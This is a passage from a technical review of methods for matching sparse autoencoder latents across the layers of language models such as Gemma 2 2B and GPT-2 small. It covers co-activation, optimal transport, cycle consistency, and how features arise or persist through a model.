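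Causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation because a cosine is at most 1 in absolute value. If two latents have a co-activation of 0.6 and a transformed cosine of 0.5, their causal similarity is 0.3.

The transformed cosine can be very different from the ordinary one. Suppose two latents write in the directions $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine is 0.98, which would count as an excellent link under any matching rule based on decoders. But if $J$ maps $u$ to zero, only the small, opposite components along $v$ affect the output. The transformed cosine is then −1, so the latents have opposite effects whenever they fire together.

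In a real model, $J$ varies from token to token, so the limit on causal similarity becomes a co-activation weighted by how sensitive the output is to the two latents at each token. Two latents that rarely fire together could still have similar effects on average if the output is very sensitive to them on the few tokens they share. Even this limit is approximate, because it treats the effect of removing each latent as linear.

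### From one place to several layers

Activation similarity works the same way for latents in different layers, since it needs only their activations on the same tokens. But it can miss some links because attention blocks move information between tokens. A latent in a later layer may fire a few tokens after the earlier-layer latent it depends on.

Decoder similarity depends on how far the layers use their shared coordinates in the same way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tested this by applying an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers without retraining it. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain was:

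| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |

At layer 10, the SAE did worse than always returning the average vector would have. One of its latents fires on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6. The test uses both the encoder and the decoder, so the directions alone may carry over better than the whole SAE does.

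The factorisation of causal similarity also extends to two layers if the output depends linearly on both. Each latent then needs its own matrix, $J_A$ or $J_B$, and the transformed cosine compares $J_A d_j$ with $J_B d_k$. The linear approximation is likely to be worse for the earlier latent, because more of the model lies between it and the output. A high score is also harder to interpret, because the two latents may affect the output separately, or the earlier one may act through the later one, in which case both measurements include the same effect.

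### Transport plans

A single feature sometimes corresponds to several latents in the next dictionary. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a speech latent that splits into one for what someone said and one for its attribution. One-to-one matching cannot represent such a split, and nearest matching keeps only the closer of the two latents.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport to divide each latent among its counterparts. They give every latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation, $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$. Because decoder directions have length one, this energy is also the average squared length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

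Write $a_j$ for the weights in one dictionary and $b_k$ for those in the other. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$, each giving the amount of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$. Row $j$ must add up to $a_j$, and column $k$ must add up to $b_k$. Moving weight between two latents costs $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is again their co-activation. The cost is 0 if their activations are always in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The best plan minimises

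$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The second term penalises plans for departing from an even spread, in which each latent's weight goes to all counterparts in proportion to their own weights. This guarantees a single best plan, but it also spreads each latent's weight over more counterparts. For SAEs with 64 latents, a latent's weight went to the equivalent of 2.7 counterparts on average when $\varepsilon$ was 0.03, and to 24 when $\varepsilon$ was 0.30. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared a dictionary with itself, 99.8% of the weight stayed on the same latent at 0.10, but only 69% did at 0.30. A latent can therefore have many counterparts in a plan without having split.

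An optimal plan pairs the latents one to one in the special case where the two dictionaries have the same size, every latent has the same weight, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Unequal weights force the plan to divide a latent's weight among several matches.

$P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$, and $P_{jk}/b_k$ is the fraction of latent $k$'s weight that comes from latent $j$. These fractions can be very different. Two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. The second latent therefore covered nearly everything the first did, and a good deal more.

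### Splitting and absorption

Suppose one dictionary has a latent with activation $z$, and the other divides its work between two latents with the same direction. One fires on some of the inputs and the other on the rest, and they account for 70% and 30% of the energy. The original latent's co-activation with the larger part is

$$\frac{0.7\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2] \times 0.7\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}} = \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$$

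and its co-activation with the smaller part is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the first link and lose the second. If a latent splits into five equal parts, each has a co-activation of only 0.45 with it, so a threshold of 0.5 would make the feature seem to disappear.

The transport plan gives the right shares, 70% and 30%. No other result is possible in this isolated example, because the two parts can receive their weight from only one latent. In a full dictionary, other latents can also receive that weight, so the shares may differ.

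Absorption is harder to recognise. Suppose one dictionary has a general latent for animals and a specific one for sheep, and both fire on the word "sheep". In the other dictionary, the animal latent does not fire on that word, and a single latent writes both the animal and the sheep directions. This gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, so training can favour it. If both contributions have strength 1, a common sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations, is 2 for the separate latents and about 1.41 for the combined one.

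Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this case, the plan recovers how much the combined latent has absorbed. If 30% of the animal latent's energy came from sheep, the plan sends 30% of that latent's weight to the combined latent and 70% to the remaining animal latent. It sends all of the original sheep latent's weight to the combined latent. An ordinary split can divide the animal latent's weight in the same 70/30 way, but here the combined latent also receives weight from the sheep latent.

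The proof assumes that the two original latents always fire in the same proportion on sheep, that no other latents take part, and that $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. It also requires costs based on co-activation. With costs based on causal similarity, the best plan can differ if the animal and sheep directions have opposite effects on the output.

### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

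Co-activation only measures whether two latents fire on the same token, so a latent for praise in film reviews and one for praise in job references score zero even though their contexts are similar. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses a distance that accounts for this similarity.

One method takes the 500 tokens on which a latent is most active and weights each by its share of the latent's total activation on them. To compare a latent in layer B with one in layer A, it uses the model's hidden states at layer A for both latents' tokens, since every token has a hidden state in every layer. Each latent becomes a weighted cloud of points in the same space. Because the weights are shares, multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change its cloud.

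The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the lowest total cost of moving the weight of one onto the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\lVert z_p - z_q \rVert$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the hidden states for tokens $p$ and $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. This distance also uses optimal transport, but it moves weight between the tokens of two latents instead of between the latents of two dictionaries. Cao and colleagues then link each latent to its nearest counterpart. To save time, they calculate the full distance only for the 25 candidates whose clouds have the closest centres.

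The test covered 100 latents for each pair of layers. A language model described the matched latents from the text on which they fire, then judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table gives the percentage of links it judged similar for this method and for two decoder-based methods: the nearest match by cosine similarity, as in Laptev and colleagues, and the folded distance of SAE Match.

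| Model and layers | Wasserstein distance | Decoder cosine | Folded decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The advantage is large on Gemma but small on GPT-2. Repeating the experiment on layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 with the same settings gave 72.2%, a change larger than the two-point lead over decoder cosine. The models may differ because of where their SAEs were placed. The GPT-2 SAEs worked on the residual stream, which carries directions from layer to layer, while the Gemma SAEs worked on the outputs of separate MLP blocks, which are less likely to write the same feature in the same direction.

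The test also favours methods based on activations, because the judge's descriptions are based on activations too. Cao and colleagues therefore also replaced latents with their matches and measured the effect on the reconstruction and the model's prediction loss. Their method had no clear advantage on these measures, and most of the differences were tiny. Some version of a decoder-based method gave a lower loss than theirs in four of the six comparisons, including both pairs of adjacent layers. For layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, the folded distance was better on both measures, with a loss of 3.800 against 3.806 and 91.30% of the variance explained against 91.27%.

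Much of the gain on Gemma seems to come from placing the tokens in a shared space rather than from comparing whole clouds. Comparing only the centres of the clouds did slightly worse than comparing whole clouds for adjacent layers, but better for layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, where 39.6% of links were judged similar. With only one token per latent, 37.6% of links between layers 12 and 13 were judged similar, well above either decoder-based method. Using 16 tokens raised this to 61.0%, and using more did not help further.

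One test used human judges and did not rely on the language model's descriptions. It used latents from one MLP layer of Gemma that respond to sums of two digits, such as "5+3=". Plotting a latent's activation on all 100 sums shows what it detects, for instance that the first number is 5. Ten volunteers compared the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and rated those from Cao and colleagues' method substantially higher. This is good evidence that the distance can separate closely related features, but the test did not cover links between layers.

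The same distance can be used to simplify a circuit, a graph of the latents that contribute to a particular output. Cao and colleagues represent each token by joining its hidden states from all layers, calculate the distance between each pair of latents in the circuit, and group nearby ones into supernodes. For circuits of 50 latents in Gemma, but not in GPT-2, a language model identified the members of these supernodes more accurately than the members of groups formed by decoder-based methods.

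## What happens when links are joined into a long chain?

A chain from layer 10 to layer 15 joins five matchings between neighbouring layers. To follow it, one looks up a latent's partner in layer 11, then that latent's partner in layer 12, and so on. For one-to-one matchings, write $P^{A\to B}$ for the permutation matrix that takes each latent of layer A to its partner in layer B. Balagansky and colleagues approximate the matching from A to C by applying the matching from A to B and then the one from B to C:

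$$P^{A\to C} \approx P^{B\to C}\,P^{A\to B}$$

Nearest matches compose in the same way, except that chains can merge. If two latents have the same nearest counterpart in B, their chains are identical from that point on.

### Composed and direct matching

Laptev and colleagues prefer composing short hops to matching A and C directly, because meaning changes so much through a model that distant layers are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues argue that the latents of different layers lie on different manifolds (curved surfaces within the space), so comparing their decoder vectors may be misleading. Composition also takes less computation. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which makes 325 pairs, but 25 matchings between neighbours connect them all. A composed chain also shows which latents lie in between. However, a mistake at any hop affects everything after it.

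Balagansky and colleagues compared direct and composed matching on Gemma 2 2B, using each to match latents at layers 10, 12 and 20 to latents at every later layer. A language model compared the descriptions of the matched latents, giving 1 for different meanings, 2 for possibly similar ones and 3 for the same meaning. The average score fell gradually with distance, and the researchers judged the similarity to be significant for about five layers. Composed matchings did adequately over short distances, especially in the later layers, but then diverged from the direct ones. The evidence beyond five layers comes only from the chains that start at layers 10 and 12, because layer 20 is five layers from the end of the model.

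Direct matching did well in this test, which weakens the case for composing, at least from layer 10 onwards. But the test gives higher scores to matches with similar descriptions, and a latent's true successor may have a different description. Suppose a praise latent at layer 10 gradually turns into a recommendation latent at layer 20, where another latent now detects praise. Direct matching would probably pick the new praise latent and score higher, although the composed chain would more accurately show what happened to the original.

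### Drift of direction

Two decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9 look like a close match, but the angle between them is about 26 degrees, and angles can add up. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) starts from the fact that the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles with any third vector. If one hop turns the direction by $\alpha$ and the next by $\beta$, and the two angles add up to no more than 180 degrees, the lowest cosine that the ends can have is

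$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

If two hops each have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between the first and last directions can be as low as 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. It falls this far only if both hops turn the direction the same way in the same plane. If each turn is random and independent of the earlier ones, the subtracted term is zero on average. In a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost always close to zero, so the cosines approximately multiply.

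| Hops, each with cosine 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cosine between the ends | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| Cosine if the turns are independent | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Every link can therefore have a high cosine similarity while the features at the two ends of the chain are unrelated or even opposite. Similarity to the starting feature falls much faster when the links are weaker. In their experiments on activating a topic, Laptev and colleagues kept links in the residual stream with cosines as low as 0.5. Five links at that threshold, each turning in an independent direction, leave a cosine of 0.03 between the ends, about what two random directions would have.

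Drift may also be smaller than the table suggests. Suppose the model keeps a feature's direction fixed, and each SAE learns it with a small error of its own. If the learned directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.9, so do those 20 hops apart, because the errors do not accumulate. A drifting chain can have the same hop scores, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the ends of the chain directly.

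Meaning can also drift along a chain. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer 12 latent described as mentions of London backwards through Gemma 2 2B and found that its predecessors in the early layers were related to fashion. This could be a matching error, but the latent may really carry some of the earlier meaning, since other researchers had already noticed that amplifying it too strongly made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. *Cross Layer Feature Alignment and Steering*, a summary of this work by the same group, leaves open whether the latent mixes two features, has a poor description or reflects an SAE error.

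### Wrong links

Suppose each link has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent. A chain of $n$ links is then free of errors with probability $0.95^n$, which is 77% for five links, 46% for the 15 links from layer 10 to layer 25, and 28% for the 25 links through the whole of Gemma 2 2B. For 90% of the 25-link chains to be free of errors, each link would need a 99.6% chance of being right.

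A single error matters because later links rarely undo it. If a chain tracking praise wrongly links to a latent for enthusiasm at layer 13, the remaining links may all be correct for enthusiasm and have high scores. The only sign of the mistake is one weaker link, and even that may be missing if the two latents are similar.

Real errors are probably not independent. A latent that fires on a distinctive set of inputs should be easy to match at every layer, while one with near-duplicates may be hard to match at any layer. Suppose the links of half the latents are always right and those of the other half are right 90% of the time. The average accuracy is again 95%, but 60% of 15-hop chains are free of errors instead of 46%. Among chains for the harder half, only 21% are free of errors.

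Errors also cluster in other ways. In a one-to-one matching, if one latent is wrongly matched to another's correct counterpart, the other latent must get a wrong match too. A poor dictionary at one layer can damage every chain that passes through that layer. Matching the layers on either side directly would avoid this.

Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Harmony in Diversity*, measured how much matching neurons through an intermediate network can change the result. They trained image classifiers from different random starting points and matched their neurons one to one by correlation. For three networks A, B and C, they compared matching B to C directly with matching B to A and then A to C. On average, between 50% and 80% of neurons got a different partner when matched through A.

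These figures give a rough limit on how accurate the matchings could have been. If each of the three matchings is right for a given neuron with probability $p$, independently of the others, the two routes agree at least $p^3$ of the time, so agreement of 20% to 50% means that $p$ is at most 58% to 79%. The calculation assumes that every neuron has one true partner. Horoi and colleagues doubt this, because they think a feature of one network is often spread over several neurons of another. Neighbouring layers of a single model should be easier to match than separate networks, because they share a residual stream.

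### Cycle consistency

Researchers in image matching have long checked matches by comparing two routes between the same images. Given many photographs of cats, a program might match the tip of the left ear in one photograph to the same point in another. Wang, Zhou and Daniilidis (2017) explain in *Multi-Image Semantic Matching by Mining Consistent Features* that a set of matchings is cycle-consistent if, for any three images, the direct match between two of them agrees with the match through the third. This condition is the composition formula from above with an equals sign.

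Some points are missing from some images, for example because the cat has turned its head. *Joint Deep Multi-Graph Matching and 3D Geometry Learning* (Ye, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2021) gives matching conditions that allow for this. Each point must match itself, and the matching from image B to image A must be the reverse of the one from A to B. If a point can be matched from A to C through B, the direct match from A to C must agree, but a direct match may also exist without a route through B. Similarly, the middle dictionary in a feature chain may have no latent for a particular feature. The composed chain then breaks, but a direct link can still connect the two ends.

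*Fast, Accurate and Memory-Efficient Partial Permutation Synchronization* (2022) defines inconsistency as one minus the share of matches on which the two routes agree. By this measure, the neurons in Horoi and colleagues' experiment had an inconsistency of 0.5 to 0.8.

The value of following a chain out and back as a check depends on the matching method. SAE Match finds the best pairing exactly, and a pairing scores the same in both directions, so the return path always ends at the starting latent unless there are ties. With SAE Match, passing the check is therefore no evidence that the links are right. Nearest matching can fail the check, for instance when two latents share a counterpart.

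Git Re-Basin, the network-merging method that improves one layer at a time, can also produce inconsistent matchings. In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) used it to map a network A to B, then to C and back to A. The weights ended up at a distance of about 41 from where they started, whereas consistent matchings would have given 0. Their own method matches every network to a common "universe" of neurons and matches any two networks through it, which guarantees that every such cycle returns the weights to where they started. For chains of features, the universe would be a master list of features, with each dictionary's latents assigned to entries on it.

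If the true matching is cycle-consistent, a cycle that fails to close must contain at least one wrong link. Many overlapping cycles can help locate the error. In a model with 26 layers, each pair of layers belongs to 24 triangles. If the matching between two layers is bad, most of its triangles will fail to close, while a good matching's triangles will fail only when they contain a bad one. *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (2019) shows that, under certain conditions, how wrong each matching is can be worked out from the inconsistencies of the cycles alone.

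The check misses errors that agree with one another. Suppose the matchings from A to B and from A to C both confuse praise with enthusiasm, while the matching from B to C is right. The direct route and the route through B then lead to the same wrong latent. This could easily happen when all the matchings use the same similarity measure, which may produce the same mistake each time. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) addresses a related problem, working out camera orientations from comparisons between pairs of images. It notes that exact recovery is hopeless once half or more of the comparisons are wrong in a mutually consistent way. *Cycle-Sync* (2025) recovered camera positions reliably until consistent errors made up nearly half of the data.

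A broken cycle is also weaker evidence of an error when matching features than when matching photographs. The tip of a cat's left ear is the same point in every picture, but similarity between features need not carry across hops. A latent in A can resemble one in B, which resembles one in C, even though the first and last have little in common. When a feature changes gradually, direct and composed matching may therefore reach different latents even if every hop is correct.

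### From chains to graphs

A strict chain gives each latent one predecessor and one successor. Balcells and colleagues found that many features of GPT-2 small pass from one layer to the next in this way, but some later features are close to logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a latent for praise in job references might fire when a praise latent and a job-reference latent are both active. It would then have two predecessors, and a strict chain can include only one of them.

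One-to-one chains make splits and merges look like beginnings and endings. The lineages that Stecher and colleagues follow across checkpoints run from a feature's first appearance to its last acceptable match. If a latent splits into two parts, its lineage can continue in only one of them, and the other counts as a new feature. If two latents merge, one lineage ends even though the merged latent still covers its feature. Nearest matching can show merges but not splits when run forwards, because each latent has only one successor, and splits but not merges when run backwards.

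Features also actually begin and end, in some models within a few layers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared decoder directions across the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Only 2% to 3% of the latents in any layer matched one in the next. Of the latents in the first layer, 98.2% were present in three layers or fewer, and none lasted beyond layer 11.

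Laptev and colleagues handle some of these cases in their flow graphs by also searching the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks for predecessors. One graph traces a particle physics latent back from layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 7, the latent on this path has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with its closest predecessor in the residual stream, but 0.82 with a latent related to datasets in the MLP's output. A chain through the residual stream alone would include the weak link without explaining it, whereas the graph suggests that the MLP supplied much of the new direction. The residual path, if followed back to layer 0, reaches a latent described as neglect or care in family relationships.

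Links can also carry weights, such as the fractions that Suvorikova and colleagues get from optimal transport. To compose them, one would multiply the fractions along each route, then add the products for routes that end at the same latent. If a feature splits 70/30 at each of three hops, a single chain that follows the strongest path keeps only 34% of the original weight. Composition also amplifies the artificial spreading that smoothing causes even between identical dictionaries. At the rates Suvorikova and colleagues measured for identical dictionaries, about 99% of a latent's weight would stay in place throughout five steps with weak smoothing, but only 16% with strong smoothing.

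Horoi and colleagues' results suggest that links between groups can survive composition better than one-to-one links. They aligned several networks with a common reference network by matching either single neurons or weighted combinations of neurons, then averaged the networks' weights. In one of the two architectures they tested, merging five networks instead of two lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points with combinations, but by more than 25 with the other methods, including one-to-one matching. The gap was smaller in the other architecture. Accurate merging also doesn't require links that a person can interpret.

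Graphs quickly become hard to read as chains grow. Keeping two successors for every latent can produce 32 endpoints after five hops and more than 8,000 after 13. Researchers therefore have to drop weak links, and the cutoff they choose affects where a feature seems to begin. For example, the particle physics path has another weak hop at layer 17, where the cosine with the closest predecessor in the residual stream is 0.48. A cutoff of 0.5 would drop this link, so the feature could begin no earlier than layer 17, but with a cutoff of 0.4 it could begin as early as layer 7.

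## What do chains show about a representation's path through a language model?

Some features pass through many layers almost unchanged, while others appear, change or vanish. The number in each group depends heavily on the method. In Gemma 2 2B, later layers seem to inherit more of their features than earlier layers do, but the results for GPT-2 small suggest the opposite. In a model of gene activity, almost no features seem to persist across layers.

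### Four possible origins

A layer adds two things to the residual stream: the output $A$ of its attention block and the output $M$ of its MLP. If $R_{L-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $L$, the residual stream after it is

$$R_L = R_{L-1} + A + M$$

Everything in $R_L$ must therefore come from one of these three terms. Laptev and colleagues look for a latent's origin by comparing it with all of them. They take the decoder direction of a latent at $R_L$ and find its highest cosine similarity with any latent of the SAE at $R_{L-1}$. They then do the same for the SAEs at $M$ and $A$. The three scores give four cases:

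| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over: the feature already existed and the layer passed it on |
| High | High | Processed: the feature existed, and a block changed or reinforced it |
| Low | High | Newborn: a block created the feature |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

An unexplained latent also has a source in the sum, but no single earlier latent resembles it. For example, if its direction is an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions, its cosine with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

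The cutoffs for high and low differ from layer to layer, and Laptev and colleagues don't list them. The omission matters for borderline cases, including one in their main example.

### Origins by layer

Two latents with similar directions may still fire on different tokens, so Laptev and colleagues checked their matches on text. They drew 250 samples each from general web text, simple synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code, and picked five random tokens per sample, 5,000 in all. For every latent active on those tokens, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, they recorded which of its three closest matches were also active. They sorted the latents into eight groups, seven for the different combinations of active matches and one, called "From nowhere", for latents with no active match.

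The groups are based on which matches are active and the four cases on cosines, so they don't correspond exactly. Laptev and colleagues suspect that latents whose only active matches are in the MLP or attention output are mostly newborn, and that those with active matches in both the residual stream and a block are mostly processed. The cosines differ between groups in the expected way. For example, latents from the MLP alone and latents from the MLP and attention together had significantly different attention scores in 100% of the tests across layers and text sets. However, their residual scores also differed significantly in 67% of the tests and their MLP scores in 72%, and with so many latents even a small difference can be statistically significant.

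The mix of origins changes in three stages:

- **Layers 0 to 5:** Origins are uncertain. Many latents have no active match, or only one in the previous residual stream.
- **Layers 6 to 15:** The proportions are fairly stable.
- **Layers 16 to 25:** A growing share of latents comes from the previous residual stream alone. The share from the MLP alone has a bump at about layer 18 and then declines, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

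Some of the early uncertainty may come from the SAEs. Laptev and colleagues took their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE latents, so they probably used the same Gemma SAEs as Balagansky and colleagues. In those SAEs, the number of active latents per token is very uneven in layers 0 to 4 and steadies at layer 5, the same layer where the origins become more stable.

The late rise in carried-over features fits what other researchers have found without SAEs. In most of the pretrained Qwen models in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), the middle layers add vectors nearly perpendicular to the residual stream. Later layers add smaller vectors that point increasingly in the stream's direction. These updates mostly strengthen what is already there, so they should introduce fewer new features.

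The proportions in the later layers differed between the text sets. Laptev and colleagues point out that the Python code contains the least natural language and the stories contain the simplest, but they don't test whether this causes the difference.

Laptev and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The three stages appeared again, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16 of 32, and the share from the residual stream rose towards the end. But attention, a rare origin in Gemma, was common in Llama. The researchers suspect they didn't train their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough, so the low share of attention origins in Gemma is weak evidence about the model.

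"From nowhere" was the largest group for Gemma overall. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some of these latents fire sporadically and that others have the wrong match. A latent's group can also change with the context. Latents that came from attention alone on one token had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group for attention and the residual stream together. A latent's origin is therefore specific to a token, and it may take many tokens to identify its usual origin.

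### A particle physics latent

The main flow graph from Laptev and colleagues starts at latent 14,548 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. This latent responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles. The graph leaves out MLP matches with a cosine similarity below 0.25. The table shows selected layers, with shortened Neuronpedia descriptions.

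| Layer | Latent in the residual stream | Match in the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,403: neglect or care in families | 12,987: quotation marks and dialogue |
| 1 | 13,755: metaphors and scientific terms | 16,168: astronomical phenomena |
| 2 | 12,939: numerical data from surveys | |
| 4 | 11,935: particle physics | |
| 5 | 14,558: mathematical notation or scientific data | |
| 6 | 2,452: dark matter detection | |
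| 7 | 16,335: particle physics measurements | 6,110: datasets and classification |
| 11 | 7,614: W and Z bosons | |
| 16 | 10,649: particle physics experiments | |
| 17 | 8,130: gauge bosons and their interactions | 8,454: gauge theories |
| 20 | 12,523: particle physics and the Standard Model | 601: quantum mechanics |
| 24 | 14,548: particle physics and the Standard Model | 11,342: theoretical physics |

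Laptev and colleagues interpret this as a path from science and experiments in general, through measurements in particle physics, to theory. They attribute the main changes to the MLPs at layers 7 and 17. The layer 7 MLP appears to shift the representation from a vague theme of experimentation to data and measurement. The layer 17 MLP appears to add gauge theory, the mathematical framework behind the Standard Model.

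They class both latents as processed, meaning that an existing feature changed. The cosines support this better at layer 17 than at layer 7. At layer 17, the latent has a cosine of 0.48 with the previous residual latent and 0.79 with the MLP latent. If those two predecessors are perpendicular, the squared cosines are their separate shares of the new direction's squared length, 23% for the previous residual latent and 62% for the MLP latent. At layer 7, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.82, so the shares are 9% and 67%. Unless 0.30 counts as high at that layer, the latent there is newborn by the rules in the first table, and the particle physics feature at layer 24 may have no real ancestor before layer 7.

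The weak link at layer 7, with a cosine of 0.30, is probably not pure chance. Among 16,000 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But real dictionaries contain many related directions, so the link may just mean that both latents relate to physics.

The changes in meaning are harder to judge than the cosines because they depend on short, automatically generated descriptions. W and Z bosons are gauge bosons, so the theme that the MLP supposedly adds at layer 17 was arguably present at layer 11. It's also easy to explain a graph after seeing it. The flow graph of a latent for weddings begins with official meetings and agreements, and Laptev and colleagues suggest that this explains the latent's association with ceremonies. They may be right, but they would probably have found a connection for many other early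 descriptions too.

### Inheritance, combination and specialisation in GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues studied whole dictionaries instead of tracing chosen latents. They counted a latent of GPT-2 small as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of each layer's latents disappear by the next layer, where more than half of the latents are new. In the later layers, both figures rise to about 80%.

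One chain that does continue has a latent in each of layers 0 to 5, linked by correlations of 0.96 or more. The latents' descriptions range from panic and anxiety to "a sense of urgency or crisis", but the latents fire on nearly the same tokens, so most of the apparent change in meaning comes from the descriptions. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, the first latent's description mentions padding and cushioning, while the second's mentions objects with flat surfaces. Balcells and colleagues checked the text and found that the first latent was responding to the words "pad" and "pads". Similar errors could explain some of the changes in meaning in the particle physics graph.

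A latent with no counterpart in the next SAE may still be present in the residual stream if that SAE fails to capture it. Balcells and colleagues tested this by checking whether the SAE's reconstruction error contained the missing latent's direction. They found no sign of it and concluded that these features no longer exist downstream, perhaps because they split or merged. The test can't distinguish a feature that has disappeared from one that the next SAE reconstructs with several other latents, because neither would appear in the error. It would also miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

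Some new latents look like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia resembles an AND because it almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents both do, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. A layer 1 latent for the word "Life" resembles an OR because it almost always fires when either of two earlier latents does, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". In the main examples, the necessity or sufficiency of each link is at least 0.999.

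These scores test only half of each logical relation. If a later latent has a necessity of 0.99 with each of two earlier ones, both must be active at least 98% of the time when it is active. But they could be active together on many tokens where it is inactive, which a true AND would not allow. Likewise, the "Life" latent could be active when neither of its predecessors is. Balcells and colleagues call the relations approximate and give examples without counting them, so it isn't clear how many new latents arise this way.

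They also give examples of latents that become more specialised. One layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a post by the same team, shows the general latent leading to several later ones that respond to the word in mutually exclusive contexts. Similarly, a layer 5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, while a related one in layer 7 responds mainly to the titles of law enforcement officials. Attention may cause this, since by later layers it has had more chances to bring in information from surrounding words. Balcells and colleagues again don't count how often this happens, and they say they have no theory of how specialisation happens.

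The results for GPT-2 and Gemma seem to conflict, since inheritance falls in the later layers of one model and rises in the later layers of the other. The models may differ, but the studies also measure inheritance differently. Balcells and colleagues count every latent in the dictionary once and require nearly identical activations. Laptev and colleagues count a latent each time it is active, which gives frequent latents more weight, and only require its closest match to be active on the same token. If a late layer carried over its most frequent features but replaced most of its rare ones, both patterns would appear in the same model.

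### Almost no persistence in a model of cells

In Geneformer, whose inputs are genes ranked by their activity in a cell, the share of latents with a match in the next layer was only 2% to 3%. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* required a decoder cosine above 0.7 for a match. The counts for the 4,608 latents of layer 0, compared directly with later layers, are:

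| Later layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a match | 114 | 93 | 67 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the latents lose their match at the first hop, but a small group keeps its directions for several layers. If every hop kept 2.5% of the latents, only about three would remain at layer 2, instead of 93.

The small group seems to have little to do with known biology. Of the latents present in at most three layers, 59.6% responded to genes that biological databases associate with a common function or process, compared with 3.7% of those present in four to ten layers. The atlas concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer instead of carrying them from one layer to the next.

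### Model, threshold or measure?

In GPT-2 small, up to half of the latents pass through a layer, compared with 2% to 3% in Geneformer. But the first figure comes from correlations between activations and the second from cosines between directions. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that either measure can be high when the other is zero, so the gap may be only weak evidence of a difference between the models.

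The best evidence that the measure matters comes from Geneformer. When the atlas compared activations instead of directions, between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had a link to a layer five or six layers later. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) also removed latents from Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, and mapped 96,892 effects on later latents. Latents in different layers are clearly connected even when their directions don't match.

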